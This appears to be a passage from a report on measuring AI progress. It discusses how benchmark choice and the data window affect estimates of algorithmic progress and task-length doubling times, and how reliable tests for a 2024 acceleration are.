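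Zhu also tested the result by removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, the removal lowered the yearly fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51, about as much as the main estimate itself. The rate of progress depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on their order. The 6-fold estimate of algorithmic progress relies on a similar scale of model quality, so it could be just as sensitive to the choice of benchmarks.

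### How the window changes the trend

Measures of what AI systems can do combine the effects of compute, data and methods. METR, which tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for this length, depending on when the data start.

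| Data used | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Full series since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 290-fold |

If a model can do one-hour tasks today, the trend over the longest window implies 13-hour tasks in two years, and the trend over the shortest implies 290-hour tasks, or about seven working weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published the month after METR's table, used a doubling time of about seven months, close to the slowest of the three.

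Fitting a line to a shorter window doesn't test whether the trend has changed. The fit since 2024 covers about two years and far fewer models than the full series, so a few strong releases can steepen it. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and therefore affected the short window most.

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress on their capability scale, which Epoch AI has since developed into its Capabilities Index. Their program chose April 2024 as the date that best divided the data into two straight lines. The leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an acceleration.

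The search also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when run on artificial data that had none. If we start with a 50% probability that there was a real acceleration, and the search finds 90% of real ones, a positive result raises that probability only to about 70%. METR's data suggest a similar change in 2024, but many of the same models appear in both series and the two measures are closely correlated, so their agreement adds less evidence than an independent test would.

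A more careful test re-estimates the date of the break each time it resamples the data, so its margin of error includes uncertainty about that date. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at running machine-learning experiments, does this for the doubling time of its compute-based measure, which has a break. Its measure of the quality of the systems' final results shows no significant break (p = 0.12) and doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8 months).
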